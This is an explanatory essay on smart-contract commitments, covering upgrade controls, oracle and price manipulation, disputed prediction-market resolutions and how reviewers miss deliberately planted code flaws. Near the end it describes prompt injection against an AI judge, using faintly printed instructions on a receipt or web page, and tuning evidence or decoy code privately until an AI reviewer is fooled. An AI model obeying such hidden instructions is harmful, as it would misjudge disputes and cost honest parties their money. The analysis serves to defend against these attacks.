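Tornado Cash's "pool" contracts, which hold users' money while it is being mixed, are also among the best-known examples of code that its own developers can't change. The developers could update these contracts until 2020, when they permanently gave up this power in a procedure that involved more than 1,100 people. TORN holders can't vote to change the pools either, so the attacker who took over the voting in 2023 could not rewrite them.

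In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money, and six users sued. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Judge Don Willett's opinion held that the law allowed the Treasury to block only "property", which must be something a person can own. The court found that nobody can own the pool contracts, because nobody can change them, remove them or stop other people from using them.

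The Treasury's definition of property included contracts and services, but Willett decided that the pools were neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who uses an unchangeable program has no other party to deal with. A service involves human effort, whereas the program is only a tool. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

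The ruling concerns sanctions law and doesn't settle whether Ben could sue Ada. They have made an agreement with each other, and Willett distinguishes software that carries out a deal between two willing parties from a supposed contract with the software itself. Still, the reasoning suggests that it matters whether anyone can upgrade the deposit program. If Ada can, a court could order her to do so. If nobody can, the court could order her to pay Ben from her other money, but it couldn't change what the program does.

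### Why an honest author might want an escape hatch

Mistakes in unchangeable code can't be fixed. Suppose the Recorder loses the key to their account on day 10. Ada delivers the goods on time, but nobody can report it, so the program pays Ben her 100 units anyway. An honest author has good reason to want a way to deal with this, and a counterparty who refuses to allow one may have to offer her better terms.

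Larger programs have more parts that can go wrong. In August 2025 a researcher told the developers of Panoptic, a trading system, about a flaw that could have let attackers take all the money in its pools. Panoptic's *Position Spoofing Post Mortem* reports that users withdrew more than $4 million at the team's request, and that a rescue operation three days after the researcher's warning secured over 98 percent of what was still at risk. This approach works only if rescuers reach the money before a thief does. After finding a flaw of its own that year, Lido (2025), which runs a service for Ethereum investors, decided to build an emergency pause into future components with complex logic that depends on outside data.

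If Ada discloses an escape hatch, Ben can at least decide how much it matters to him. She can also limit it, most commonly by adding a delay or requiring other people's approval.

### Delays

A delay, often called a *timelock*, requires Ada to announce a change publicly some time before it takes effect. This works well for people who can withdraw their money first, such as the investors in an exchange. Ben has no money in the deposit program to withdraw. His risk comes from having already turned away his other suppliers, so a week's warning gives him only a week to find new ones.

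A delay protects him fully only if it outlasts the commitment. Suppose the delay is 35 days and he checks on day 0 that no change is pending. No new change can take effect before day 35, and he can call `settle` and collect his money on day 31. But a repair would also take 35 days. If the Recorder loses their key on day 10, Ada can't replace them until day 45, two weeks after the program should have paid out. Any delay short enough to allow repairs before the deadline also allows Ada to escape the commitment before then.

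An emergency pause seems to offer a compromise, because it stops the program at once and leaves time to think. If Ada can pause the program indefinitely, however, she never has to pay. Even a limited pause can be dangerous in combination with a delay. Suppose that she can pause payments for up to 10 days and that changes take 35 days:

1. On day 1, she announces new code that refunds her in all cases.
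2. On day 30, she pauses the program, so Ben cannot collect on day 31.
3. On day 36, the new code takes effect while the program is still paused.
4. On day 40, the pause ends and she takes the money.

Each power looks harmless alone. To be safe, the delay must be longer than the commitment plus the longest possible pause, or the pause must also stop the countdown on pending changes. The delay must also apply to changes to its own length, or Ada could first reduce it to zero.

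### Approval by several parties

The other common limit is a *multisignature* arrangement, in which a change needs approval from several key holders, such as three out of five. This is meant to stop Ada from acting alone, but Ben has to know who the other key holders are, because blockchain accounts don't come with names and Ada could own three of the five.

Independent key holders can all make the same mistake. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.4 billion in ether from Bybit, the exchange that later published the survey of freezing powers. The ether was in a proxy wallet, and a group of people had to approve transfers from it. According to Vora and colleagues, the thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website the group used to approve transactions. They altered the site so that the group saw a routine transfer but signed an instruction to replace the proxy's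 implementation. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same website. The signers needed to check the instruction on their own signing devices.

Ada and Ben could instead agree that any change needs both their signatures. Ada then cannot escape without Ben's consent, and they can still fix a fault if they both want to. But one of them may profit from the fault. If the Recorder's lost key means that Ben will get 100 units as well as his goods, he has little reason to sign, and Ada is little better off than with unchangeable code.

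Joint consent also weakens commitments that would hurt both sides. The deposit program pays Ben whatever Ada loses, so they gain nothing jointly by cancelling the penalty. If it instead destroyed the 100 units when Ada failed to deliver, both would prefer, once she had failed, to change the program and split the money. Ada could foresee this, so a penalty of 100 might deter her only as much as one of 50. Renegotiation would also weaken the punishments in Tennenholtz's general construction if carrying them out hurts everyone. They deter cheating in the model because nobody can renegotiate after submitting a program.

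Ada could also keep the power to make changes while she tests the program and give it up when she deposits the money. As Willett notes, making a contract unchangeable is irreversible. If she later writes a better version, she can publish it at a new address and let Ben decide whether to switch. This is probably the best arrangement for a twelve-line program that runs for a month, because she and Ben can look for mistakes beforehand and name a second Recorder in case the first loses their key. It is much less suitable for a large program that has to run for years, because its developers are unlikely to find every serious fault before they give up control.

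## How can manipulated inputs undo honest code?

Ben's fourth requirement is that the program receives true information from outside. A smart contract can't check a warehouse or a website directly, because every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same steps. It therefore relies on an *oracle*, a source that supplies the program with facts about the outside world. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that an attacker who corrupts this source doesn't need to break the blockchain itself. Researchers call this the oracle problem. The program can bind Ada only to what the oracle reports, even if the report is false.

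The Recorder is the oracle for the deposit program. If the Recorder reports a delivery by day 30, Ada gets her money back, even if the goods never left her warehouse. If the Recorder reports no delivery, Ben gets 100 units, even if the goods are on his shelves. The twelve lines work correctly in both cases, but whoever controls the delivery record decides who gets the money.

Both parties have a reason to bribe the Recorder. If delivering would cost Ada 60 units, she would pay up to 60 for a false report. Once she has delivered, Ben would pay up to 100 for silence. They could appoint three Recorders and require reports from two, but that doesn't change how much a false record is worth to either party, so Ada could still offer two Recorders up to 30 each.

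An honest Recorder does not protect against false reports if somebody else can send them in the Recorder's name. In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attacker broke into the systems that supplied Ostium's prices, passed off false prices as valid, and quickly opened and closed large trades that the false prices made profitable. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a forged price report that made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions of dollars. The attacker then borrowed against that collateral.

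### Moving a price

If a program reads its price from a market, an attacker can change that input by trading in the market, without forging anything. Many blockchain exchanges use a pool of two currencies, X and Y, instead of matching buyers with sellers. Traders can put in one currency and take out the other, as long as the amount of X in the pool multiplied by the amount of Y stays the same. The price of X is the amount of Y divided by the amount of X, so if the pool holds 1,000 X and 1,000,000 Y, the price of one X is 1,000 Y.

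| | X in the pool | Y in the pool | Price of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 Y |
| **After someone pays in 414,000 Y** | 707 | 1,414,000 | 2,000 Y |

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formula. If the pool starts with y₀ of currency Y, multiplying the price by r takes a payment of

y₀(√r − 1).

The attacker receives 293 X for the 414,000 Y and can reverse the trade in the same transaction, before anyone else can trade. The pool then returns the 414,000 Y minus fees. With a fee of 0.3 percent on each trade, the round trip costs about 2,000 Y. The attacker can borrow the 414,000 Y with a *flash loan*, which is taken out and repaid within one transaction. The lender doesn't ask for security, because the network cancels the whole transaction if the repayment fails.

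Ada could use this to escape a commitment. Suppose she secures a larger promise with 200 X, and the program lets her withdraw any excess over 200,000 Y, valued at the pool's current price. At first there is no excess, but in a single transaction she can borrow the Y, double the price, withdraw 100 X, reverse the trade and repay the loan. She recovers half her security, worth 100,000 Y, for about 2,000 Y.

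The program could make this harder by using the price from the end of the previous *block*, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. Ada would then have to leave the distorted price in place long enough for other traders to profit from it. They would sell X to the pool until the price returned to normal, leaving her with 293 X that cost her 414,000 Y and are worth only 293,000. Müller and colleagues give the loss as

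y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2),

which is about 121,000 Y when the price doubles. That is more than the 100,000 Y she would recover, so the program might seem safe. But if she raises the price by only 35 percent, she loses about 23,000 Y and can withdraw X worth about 52,000. For small changes, her loss grows with the square of the distortion, while her gain grows roughly in proportion to it. The amount at stake matters too. With ten times as much security in the program, even doubling the price would be very profitable. Müller and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of each distortion with the most that anyone could gain from it, and requiring the cost to be far higher.

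Averaging the price over time raises the cost much further. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute average covers 150 blocks. To double that average by distorting one block, Ada would have to raise the price in that block to 151 times its normal level. That would take about 11.3 million Y, of which she would lose about 10.4 million to other traders. Keeping the price at double its normal level for all 150 blocks would cost about 18 million Y if other traders corrected it after every block.

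These figures assume that other traders get the chance to respond. *ACon²* (2022) cites research showing that attackers can reduce the cost by colluding with the people who produce blocks. It also attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to averaging prices over too short a period. But an average over a longer period lags behind the real price. If X suddenly lost half its value, the program would overvalue Ada's security until the average caught up.

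### The Mango Markets case

Mango Markets was a platform where people could borrow against their cryptocurrency without anyone having to approve the loan. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used it to obtain about $110 million:

1. He traded with himself, using one account to bet that the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise and another account to take the other side.
2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, which supplied the price that Mango's program used. The price rose more than tenfold.
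3. The first account now showed a huge profit. The program accepted this as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed other users' cryptocurrency against it.

Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) explained that this left the government free to prosecute those charges again.

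Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg on the wire fraud charge because he found no evidence that Eisenberg had deceived Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no proof that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors had argued that when Eisenberg pressed the "borrow" button, he implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that the program measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

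The ruling doesn't make everything a program permits lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that what Mango's code allowed did not affect how the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. The court assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market.

Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their filing of 22 December 2025, in which they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide set out borrowers' obligations. They also argue that the program was ordinary software under human control, since people could pause it and did so after the attack. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

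The absence of a promise was central to the acquittal. Ben would probably be in a stronger position than Mango's users if Ada also promised him in writing not to influence the program's inputs.

### Careless authors and dishonest ones

Eisenberg didn't write Mango's program, but an author can choose an input precisely because it is easy to move. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Price is Only the Symptom*, studied 276 attacks that manipulated prices or other financial values, with total losses of $524 million. One victim was EGD Finance, which paid rewards in its own token, EGD. In simplified form, the program did the following:

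```
price  = dollars in the pool / EGD in the pool
reward = amount owed / price
pay the reward in EGD
```

The arithmetic is correct. An attacker used a flash loan to distort the pool, and the program paid out far too many tokens.

An author who had never heard of flash loans could easily write these lines, and so could one who planned to exploit them. Ben can't tell from the code which of them did, because the weakness depends on how much money is in the pool and who can remove it. Under Müller and colleagues' formula, a pool with a hundredth of the money costs a hundredth as much to move. A dishonest Ada might choose a small pool, or a large one in which most of the money is hers. If she withdrew that money on day 29, an input that was expensive to move when Ben checked it would become cheap to move just before the program used it.

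If he accused her of planning this, she could call it an honest mistake. Messages in which she discussed the weakness, or blockchain records linking her to the pool's money, would be better evidence than the program itself.

Automated tools don't solve this problem. Wu and colleagues tested seven of them, and the best detected only 50.4 percent of the real attacks in the evaluation. Tools that examine a program before an attack also raised false alarms, mainly because they didn't properly check whether somebody could exploit what they found. For example, they might flag a value without establishing whether an attacker could control it, which Ben needs to know.

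*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compared 218 thefts and other exploits between January 2022 and March 2026 with 23,818 published audit findings. Oracle and price manipulation accounted for 43 of the incidents and $666 million, or 8.6 percent of all losses, but only 4.3 percent of the audit findings, although that last share more than doubled over the period. Beyer warns that many of the attacked programs had no public audit, so the difference doesn't measure how often auditors miss this kind of flaw. Totals also depend on what researchers count. *How DeFi Protocols Choose Oracle Providers* (2025) cites an estimate of about $403 million in losses from oracle manipulation in 2022 alone.

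### Voting on what happened

No market price can tell a program whether Ada's goods arrived. One alternative is to let people report the answer and make them pay if they are wrong. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, does this through an oracle service named UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes how it works:

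1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which they can lose if the proposal is wrong.
2. If nobody disputes the proposal within a set period, between two hours and two days, it becomes final.
3. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. They commit to their votes before revealing them, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

The design assumes that buying enough tokens to control the vote would cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. But the system has no independent record of the truth, so a vote counts as incorrect if it differs from the winning answer. Voters therefore do best by predicting how the others will vote. The truth is usually the answer they expect from each other, which makes it a *Schelling point*. *SoK* (2025), a review of prediction markets, notes that voters may be afraid to choose the truth if large token holders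 visibly support a different answer.

In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. There was no agreement, but the market's implied probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The market then paid out as if the deal had happened. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes this to a large token holder who cast many votes for "yes". Polymarket admitted that the result was not what its users expected but refused to refund them. Some of UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack.

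At the time of the *SoK* review, the five largest voting accounts held 45.6 percent of the votes, and the top 13 held more than 65 percent, which was enough to decide an outcome. A successful attack could reduce the token's price and make the next attack cheaper. Polymarket still settled disputes by UMA vote in autumn 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

Honest voters can also disagree about what a question means. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders argued about whether this counted as a suit. The voters decided it didn't. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports that two players were declared winners of the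 2024 world blitz chess championship, but the system for a market on the event could accept only one.

Sometimes one party controls the fact itself. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of the year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. Ada could create a similar dispute by delivering half the goods, or an empty crate.

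### What the defences rely on

Each common defence replaces trust in a single source with some other assumption.

| Defence | What has to be true | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | They don't share an owner, a supplier of data or vulnerable software | Accounts with different names may belong to one person |
| Median of the reports | Corrupt sources carry less than half the weight | It can't correct an error that most sources share |
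| Average over time | Other traders can respond before the attacker reverses the trade | The price is out of date |
| Bonded reports with disputes | Someone notices a false report in time, and the final judges are honest | Disputes take days, and the prize may exceed the cost of corrupting the judges |
| Circuit breaker, which stops the program when a value looks wrong | The limits are sensible, and whoever restarts it is trustworthy | A false alarm, or a deliberate one, delays payment |

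The median is the middle value when the reports are in order. If four sources report a price of 1,000 and a fifth reports 6,000, the mean is 2,000 but the median is still 1,000. However, Müller and colleagues found that when a program combines prices from separate pools, a small shift costs more with a mean weighted by the money in each pool than with a median. A large shift can be cheaper with the mean, because once the price in one pool has more than tripled, each further increase costs less. If traders quickly equalize prices between the pools, the cost depends only on the total money in them, whichever method the program uses.

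The software that combines the reports can also fail. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* cites an analysis that found a minority of dishonest participants in Chainlink, a large oracle network, could bias the combined price under certain attacks. Some programs ignore reports that differ too much from the rest or from recent values. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that such limits can prevent an oracle from reflecting a real, sudden price change.

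Hardware can help protect the data source. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, tested a method that uses a trusted execution environment to ensure the data source is authentic. It reduced the price distortion caused by attacks from 55.56 percent to less than 5 percent. Ben would still have to make sure Ada had no physical access to that hardware.

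If Ada can move the price, she can trigger a circuit breaker on purpose. As with an emergency pause, she may then avoid paying Ben for as long as the program stays suspended.

For the deposit program, a bonded report is probably the most practical choice. The Recorder could post a bond of more than the 100 units that either side might offer as a bribe, and Ada and Ben could each have several days to dispute the record. They would still need to agree on who decides a dispute, and the program would have to wait for the decision before paying anyone.

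### Appointing an AI model as the judge

A language model could make that decision quickly and cheaply. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a layer between automatic data feeds and human judges, who would still handle the ambiguous cases.

Wen and colleagues tested how closely models match UMA's voters. They took 259 disputed Polymarket markets and told five models to search the web for information from before the final decision. Each model judged every market three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official outcome in 89.58 percent of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03 percent. Newer models would probably do better on most questions, but agreement with the vote isn't the same as accuracy. In a case like the mineral deal, a model that looked only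 at whether there was an agreement would have answered "no" and lowered its score.

The test also didn't include evidence written to sway the model. A model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and it may fail to tell them apart. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Ada could add a line to a delivery receipt, in letters too pale for a person to notice, telling the model to treat the delivery as confirmed. If the model can search the web, she could put the same instruction on a page the model is likely to find.

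She may not need hidden instructions. If she has access to the same model, she can try thousands of versions of her evidence in private and submit the one that works best, which she couldn't do with a human judge. The model's consistency, normally an advantage, makes this easier. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96.14 percent of Wen and colleagues' cases, so a trick that worked against such a model in her private tests would probably work in the real dispute.

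The program's code would only need to send the evidence to the model and act on the answer, so it would look the same whether or not Ada had prepared evidence of this kind. Ben could ask for several different models, although the same trick might work on more than one. He could also insist on seeing all the evidence as plain text and on a right to appeal to a person. If the model could use only the delivery company's records, Ada couldn't write the evidence herself, but she and Ben would have to trust the company to keep accurate records.

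## How often do reviewers find planted flaws?

Ada does better by being honest only if q, the probability that a decoy passes Ben's inspection, is below a certain limit. That limit was one half in the earlier example and about 4 percent when cheating could earn her 50. To estimate q, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know, so they can count the ones reviewers miss.

### A backdoor in a voting program

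In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee asked security experts to review Pvote, a program for voting machines. It has only a few hundred lines, and Yee had designed it to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. For one part of the review, Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner deliberately added a bug to the version they gave the experts. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints Wagner's description of the test.

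The experts knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They also had a document that argued in detail why the original program was secure, and they could question Yee and Wagner. Yee warned them to treat both as adversaries who might lie. To save time, however, Yee and Wagner promised to answer truthfully any question that the experts could have checked mechanically, such as how the programming language works. The altered program had to pass the test that election officials normally run, in which they cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals.

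Wagner published the altered program as a puzzle for others to try, so the description omits the bug and the experts' results. The conditions are still a useful standard for judging other tests. Few counterparties get this much help, since Ben won't know whether Ada's program has a flaw, let alone which lines to search. The backdoor was also added to a program built for security, whereas Åkesson designed a whole program around its flaw. Reviewers who did well in a test like this one could do much worse against an author who planned the deception from the start.

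### Developers who miss common flaws

In a later experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. These let an attacker inject commands into the site's database, run code in a visitor's browser, or make the browser send requests the visitor didn't intend. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective.

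The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been quicker to call something a problem. Ben therefore can't pick a reviewer by years of experience or by the length of their reports, and someone has to check each problem the reviewer reports.

What reviewers are looking for seems to matter more. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a code change online. The experiment used two kinds of vulnerability: an error message that reveals sensitive information, and an encryption method that experts no longer consider safe. Some participants received no special instructions. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two further groups also got a checklist.

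Participants who knew to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. The checklists made no significant further difference, even when one was tailored to the flaws in that change. Braz and colleagues take this as evidence that developers often miss such flaws because they aren't thinking about security, although they may be able to recognize them. In an earlier experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once they were warned it was there, but 60 still could not.

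Ben can easily use this by telling his reviewer to look for ways Ada could keep her money without delivering. If he just asks the reviewer to "check the code," he will probably get comments on style and ordinary bugs. Even in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1 percent of reviewers' comments in one set of cases were about security.

A long list of reviewers is poor evidence that code is safe, despite Linus's law, the common belief that bugs in open-source software are easy to find if enough people look at the code. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release in Chromium. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Complicated or risky files may attract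 both more reviewers and more bugs, so this doesn't mean that reviewers make code worse. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities, so that kind of experience may help.

### Covert patches to Linux

None of these developers faced an author who was trying to get a flaw past them in a real project. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to get flaws past the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and the maintainers responsible for that part of the code decide whether to accept it.

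In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) explain that they looked for "immature vulnerabilities", which are harmless only because one ingredient is missing. The experiment concerned use-after-free bugs, a serious kind of bug in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. If the kernel already contains either the release or the later use, a patch can add the other while fixing something else.

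One of their patches, in simplified form, adds a single line:

```
a = reserve_memory()        # the calling code also knows this memory as c
b = reserve_memory()
if b failed:
    release(a)              # the line that the patch adds
    return error
```

The new line fixes a real memory leak. Before, the function could exit without freeing memory it had reserved. An automated testing tool had reported this leak, so the maintainers had good reason to welcome a fix. But the calling code still refers to the same memory as `c` and will use it after it has been freed. A reader who looks only at the function can't see this, and testing is unlikely to reveal it because the new line runs only when a memory allocation fails.

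The researchers' analysis tools found 921 places in the code where somebody might add a release and 4,657 where they might add a use. One person chose three of these places and prepared the patches in less than a week. The patches were easy to disguise because kernel developers had fixed 1,228 memory leaks in the previous two years, so another fix would not stand out.

Each patch changed fewer than five lines. The researchers sent the patches from an email account that didn't reveal who they were. According to Wu and Lu, whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a correct fix. None of the bugs entered the kernel.

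That description suggests that the patches passed review. destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a different version of events from LWN, a Linux news site, based on a summary the researchers released later. The researchers had sent five patches from two false accounts. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers got the bug wrong and the patch was valid. The other three did contain bugs. Maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because of the bug.

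A rejection for some other reason kept the bug out of Linux, but it wouldn't protect Ben for long. If he objected to the layout of Ada's code, she could tidy it up and send it back with the escape intact. Three patches are also far too few to measure a detection rate. Even if the maintainers had spotted all three bugs, a review process that misses 63 percent of such bugs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

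### The dispute over the experiment

The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part. Wu and Lu did not ask for ethical approval at the start because they thought they were studying a process, not people. The university's ethics board later agreed and gave them a formal exemption. But a group of security professionals and academics regarded the developers as human subjects in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference that planned to present the work.

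The row grew much larger in April 2021, when another developer at the university posted a faulty patch that came from an experimental tool. Kernel developers suspected that the deception was continuing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, announced a ban on contributions from the university and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches. The new patch was an honest mistake, and most of the old ones turned out to be acceptable.

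Establishing this took a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to re-review 435 contributions. According to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped. The board also proposed a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel community.

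Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, and IEEE S&P (2021), the conference that had accepted it, confirmed the withdrawal that May. The conference planned to add an ethics review board the following year. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Minnesota apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project.

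Wu and Lu had apologized for wasting the maintainers' time but said they could not think of a better way to run the test, though some of their critics could. Companies often send their own staff fake phishing emails, which a manager approves even though the employees don't know when to expect them. The leaders of a software project could likewise authorize planted patches and make sure that none reached users. Anyone who depends on a team of reviewers could ask for regular tests of this kind.

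Wu and Lu suggested, among other remedies, a code of conduct under which contributors promise not to introduce bugs intentionally. That might help to justify banning someone who breaks the promise, but a dishonest contributor would make it too.

### Accidental flaws and chosen ones

Kernel developers disagreed about whether a patch author's intent matters to a reviewer. In *An update on the UMN affair*, the commenter viro (2021) challenged the idea that a malicious plan gives a patch recognizable features, and asked for evidence that it makes a bug easier to catch. This objection seems right for any single bug, because a reviewer has the same chance of noticing a given line whether its author was careless or dishonest.

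The difference is in which bugs they write. Suppose that 80 percent of accidental flaws are fairly obvious and that Ben's reviewer catches 90 percent of those. The other 20 percent are subtle, and the reviewer catches a fifth of them. The reviewer then catches

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76,

or 76 percent of accidental flaws. A dishonest author who knows which flaws are subtle will use only those, so the reviewer catches 20 percent of the planted ones. Nothing about the reviewer has changed, but q has risen from 24 to 80 percent.

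Detection rates for ordinary bugs therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch the flaws in decoys. The seven vulnerabilities in the web application belonged to three well-known types, which a dishonest author would probably avoid. Research on what reviewers miss can help such an author choose a flaw. In Chromium, for example, reviewers tend to overlook problems specific to the programming language, such as C++ code that writes past the end of its allocated memory. Before designing their own bug-introducing patches, Wu and Lu studied 138 earlier ones to find out why people had failed to catch the bugs.

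Real attacks don't give a reliable rate either. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) observes that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. Nobody can count the attempts that remain undetected, so the known cases make review look better than it is.

### Who gains from cheap AI review?

An expert's fee could easily exceed the 100 units in the deposit program. AI models make it practical to review programs too small to justify that fee, and Ben can have one read the code several times before he decides. How much this protects him depends partly on how well the models review code. The SPARC test gives some idea of that, but a score on a fixed set of programs doesn't measure performance against an author who can react to the reviewer.

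False alarms limit what Ben can learn from a single warning. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 programs are decoys, and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of decoys but also flags 10 percent of honest programs. It will flag 9 decoys and 99 honest programs, so 11 out of 12 warnings will be false. If Ben rejects every flagged program, he will lose many good deals, and he may not have the skill to tell which warnings are real.

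Before publishing anything, Ada can have another model write many versions of her decoy, run the same reviewer on each, and submit only one that passes. If each version has a separate 10 percent chance of passing, she has an 88 percent chance of finding one within 20 attempts. Ben sees only the version that passed. The reviewer still catches 90 percent of decoys that people write without testing them, but Ben can't rely on that rate for a decoy Ada selected because it passed.

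Language models don't always give the same answer, so a version that passed in private might fail when Ben checks it. Ada can allow for this by testing her favourite version repeatedly. Suppose it passes 100 times in a row. If the reviewer had a 3 percent chance of catching it each time, it would pass all 100 tests less than 5 percent of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. Even at 3 percent, ten separate checks by Ben would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

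She also needs only one escape, while he has to rule out all of them. And she knows what the trigger is, so she can concentrate on disguising it.

On the other hand, Ben moves last. Once Ada has published her program and given up the power to change it, he can examine it with a model that she couldn't test against, perhaps because it came out later or because its owner doesn't offer it to the public. He can also choose instructions that she didn't expect. This helps only if he finishes before he turns away his other suppliers. If a better model finds the escape on day 20, he may have nobody else to buy from.

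Besides reading the code, an AI reviewer can run a copy of the deposit program and try to make it refund Ada without a delivery, using different dates, senders and sequences of calls. If an attempt works, Ben can repeat it to confirm that the warning isn't a false alarm. A failed attempt proves much less, since any number of trials could miss a trigger that depends on a secret value.

Cheap review might also weaken the excuse that a flaw was an honest mistake. Honest authors can run the same tools before they publish. If most do, mistakes that the tools easily find will become rare, and Ada would find it harder to explain why her program contained one. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, Ben had to prove bad faith in only about 5 percent of the cases he caught, so a small change in what people accept as an accident could deter her. This doesn't help with a decoy she has already tested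 against the usual tools, because those tools won't find its flaw.

Review that takes little effort probably favours Ben when the program is short and Ada when it is long. Twelve lines offer a limited number of ways to hide an escape, and a tireless reviewer can try most of the plausible ones, so Ada may run out of different versions before one passes. In the Linux kernel, by contrast, automated tools found more than 5,500 starting points for a single type of bug, so an author can keep trying until something gets through.

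### Why extra reviewers may add little

Ben could hire several reviewers and reject the program if any of them finds an escape. This helps less if the reviewers miss the same escapes.

Suppose that each reviewer misses 40 percent of decoys. If their mistakes are independent, two of them both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, and three miss 6.4 percent. Now suppose instead that the reviewers share a blind spot. None of them can recognize 30 percent of the decoys, and each has a 1 in 7 chance of missing any of the rest. A single reviewer still misses 40 percent, because

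0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4,

but extra reviewers help only with the decoys outside the blind spot.

| Number of reviewers | Decoys missed if mistakes are independent | Decoys missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 30.0% |

If Ada can gain 50 by cheating, Ben needs to miss fewer than about 4 percent of decoys. He can achieve this with four independent reviewers, but not with even a thousand who share the same blind spot. Adding one reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would help him more, reducing the share he misses to 16 percent or less.

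The table also assumes that Ada doesn't know about the blind spot. If she does, she can put every decoy inside it, and reviewers who share it will miss them all.

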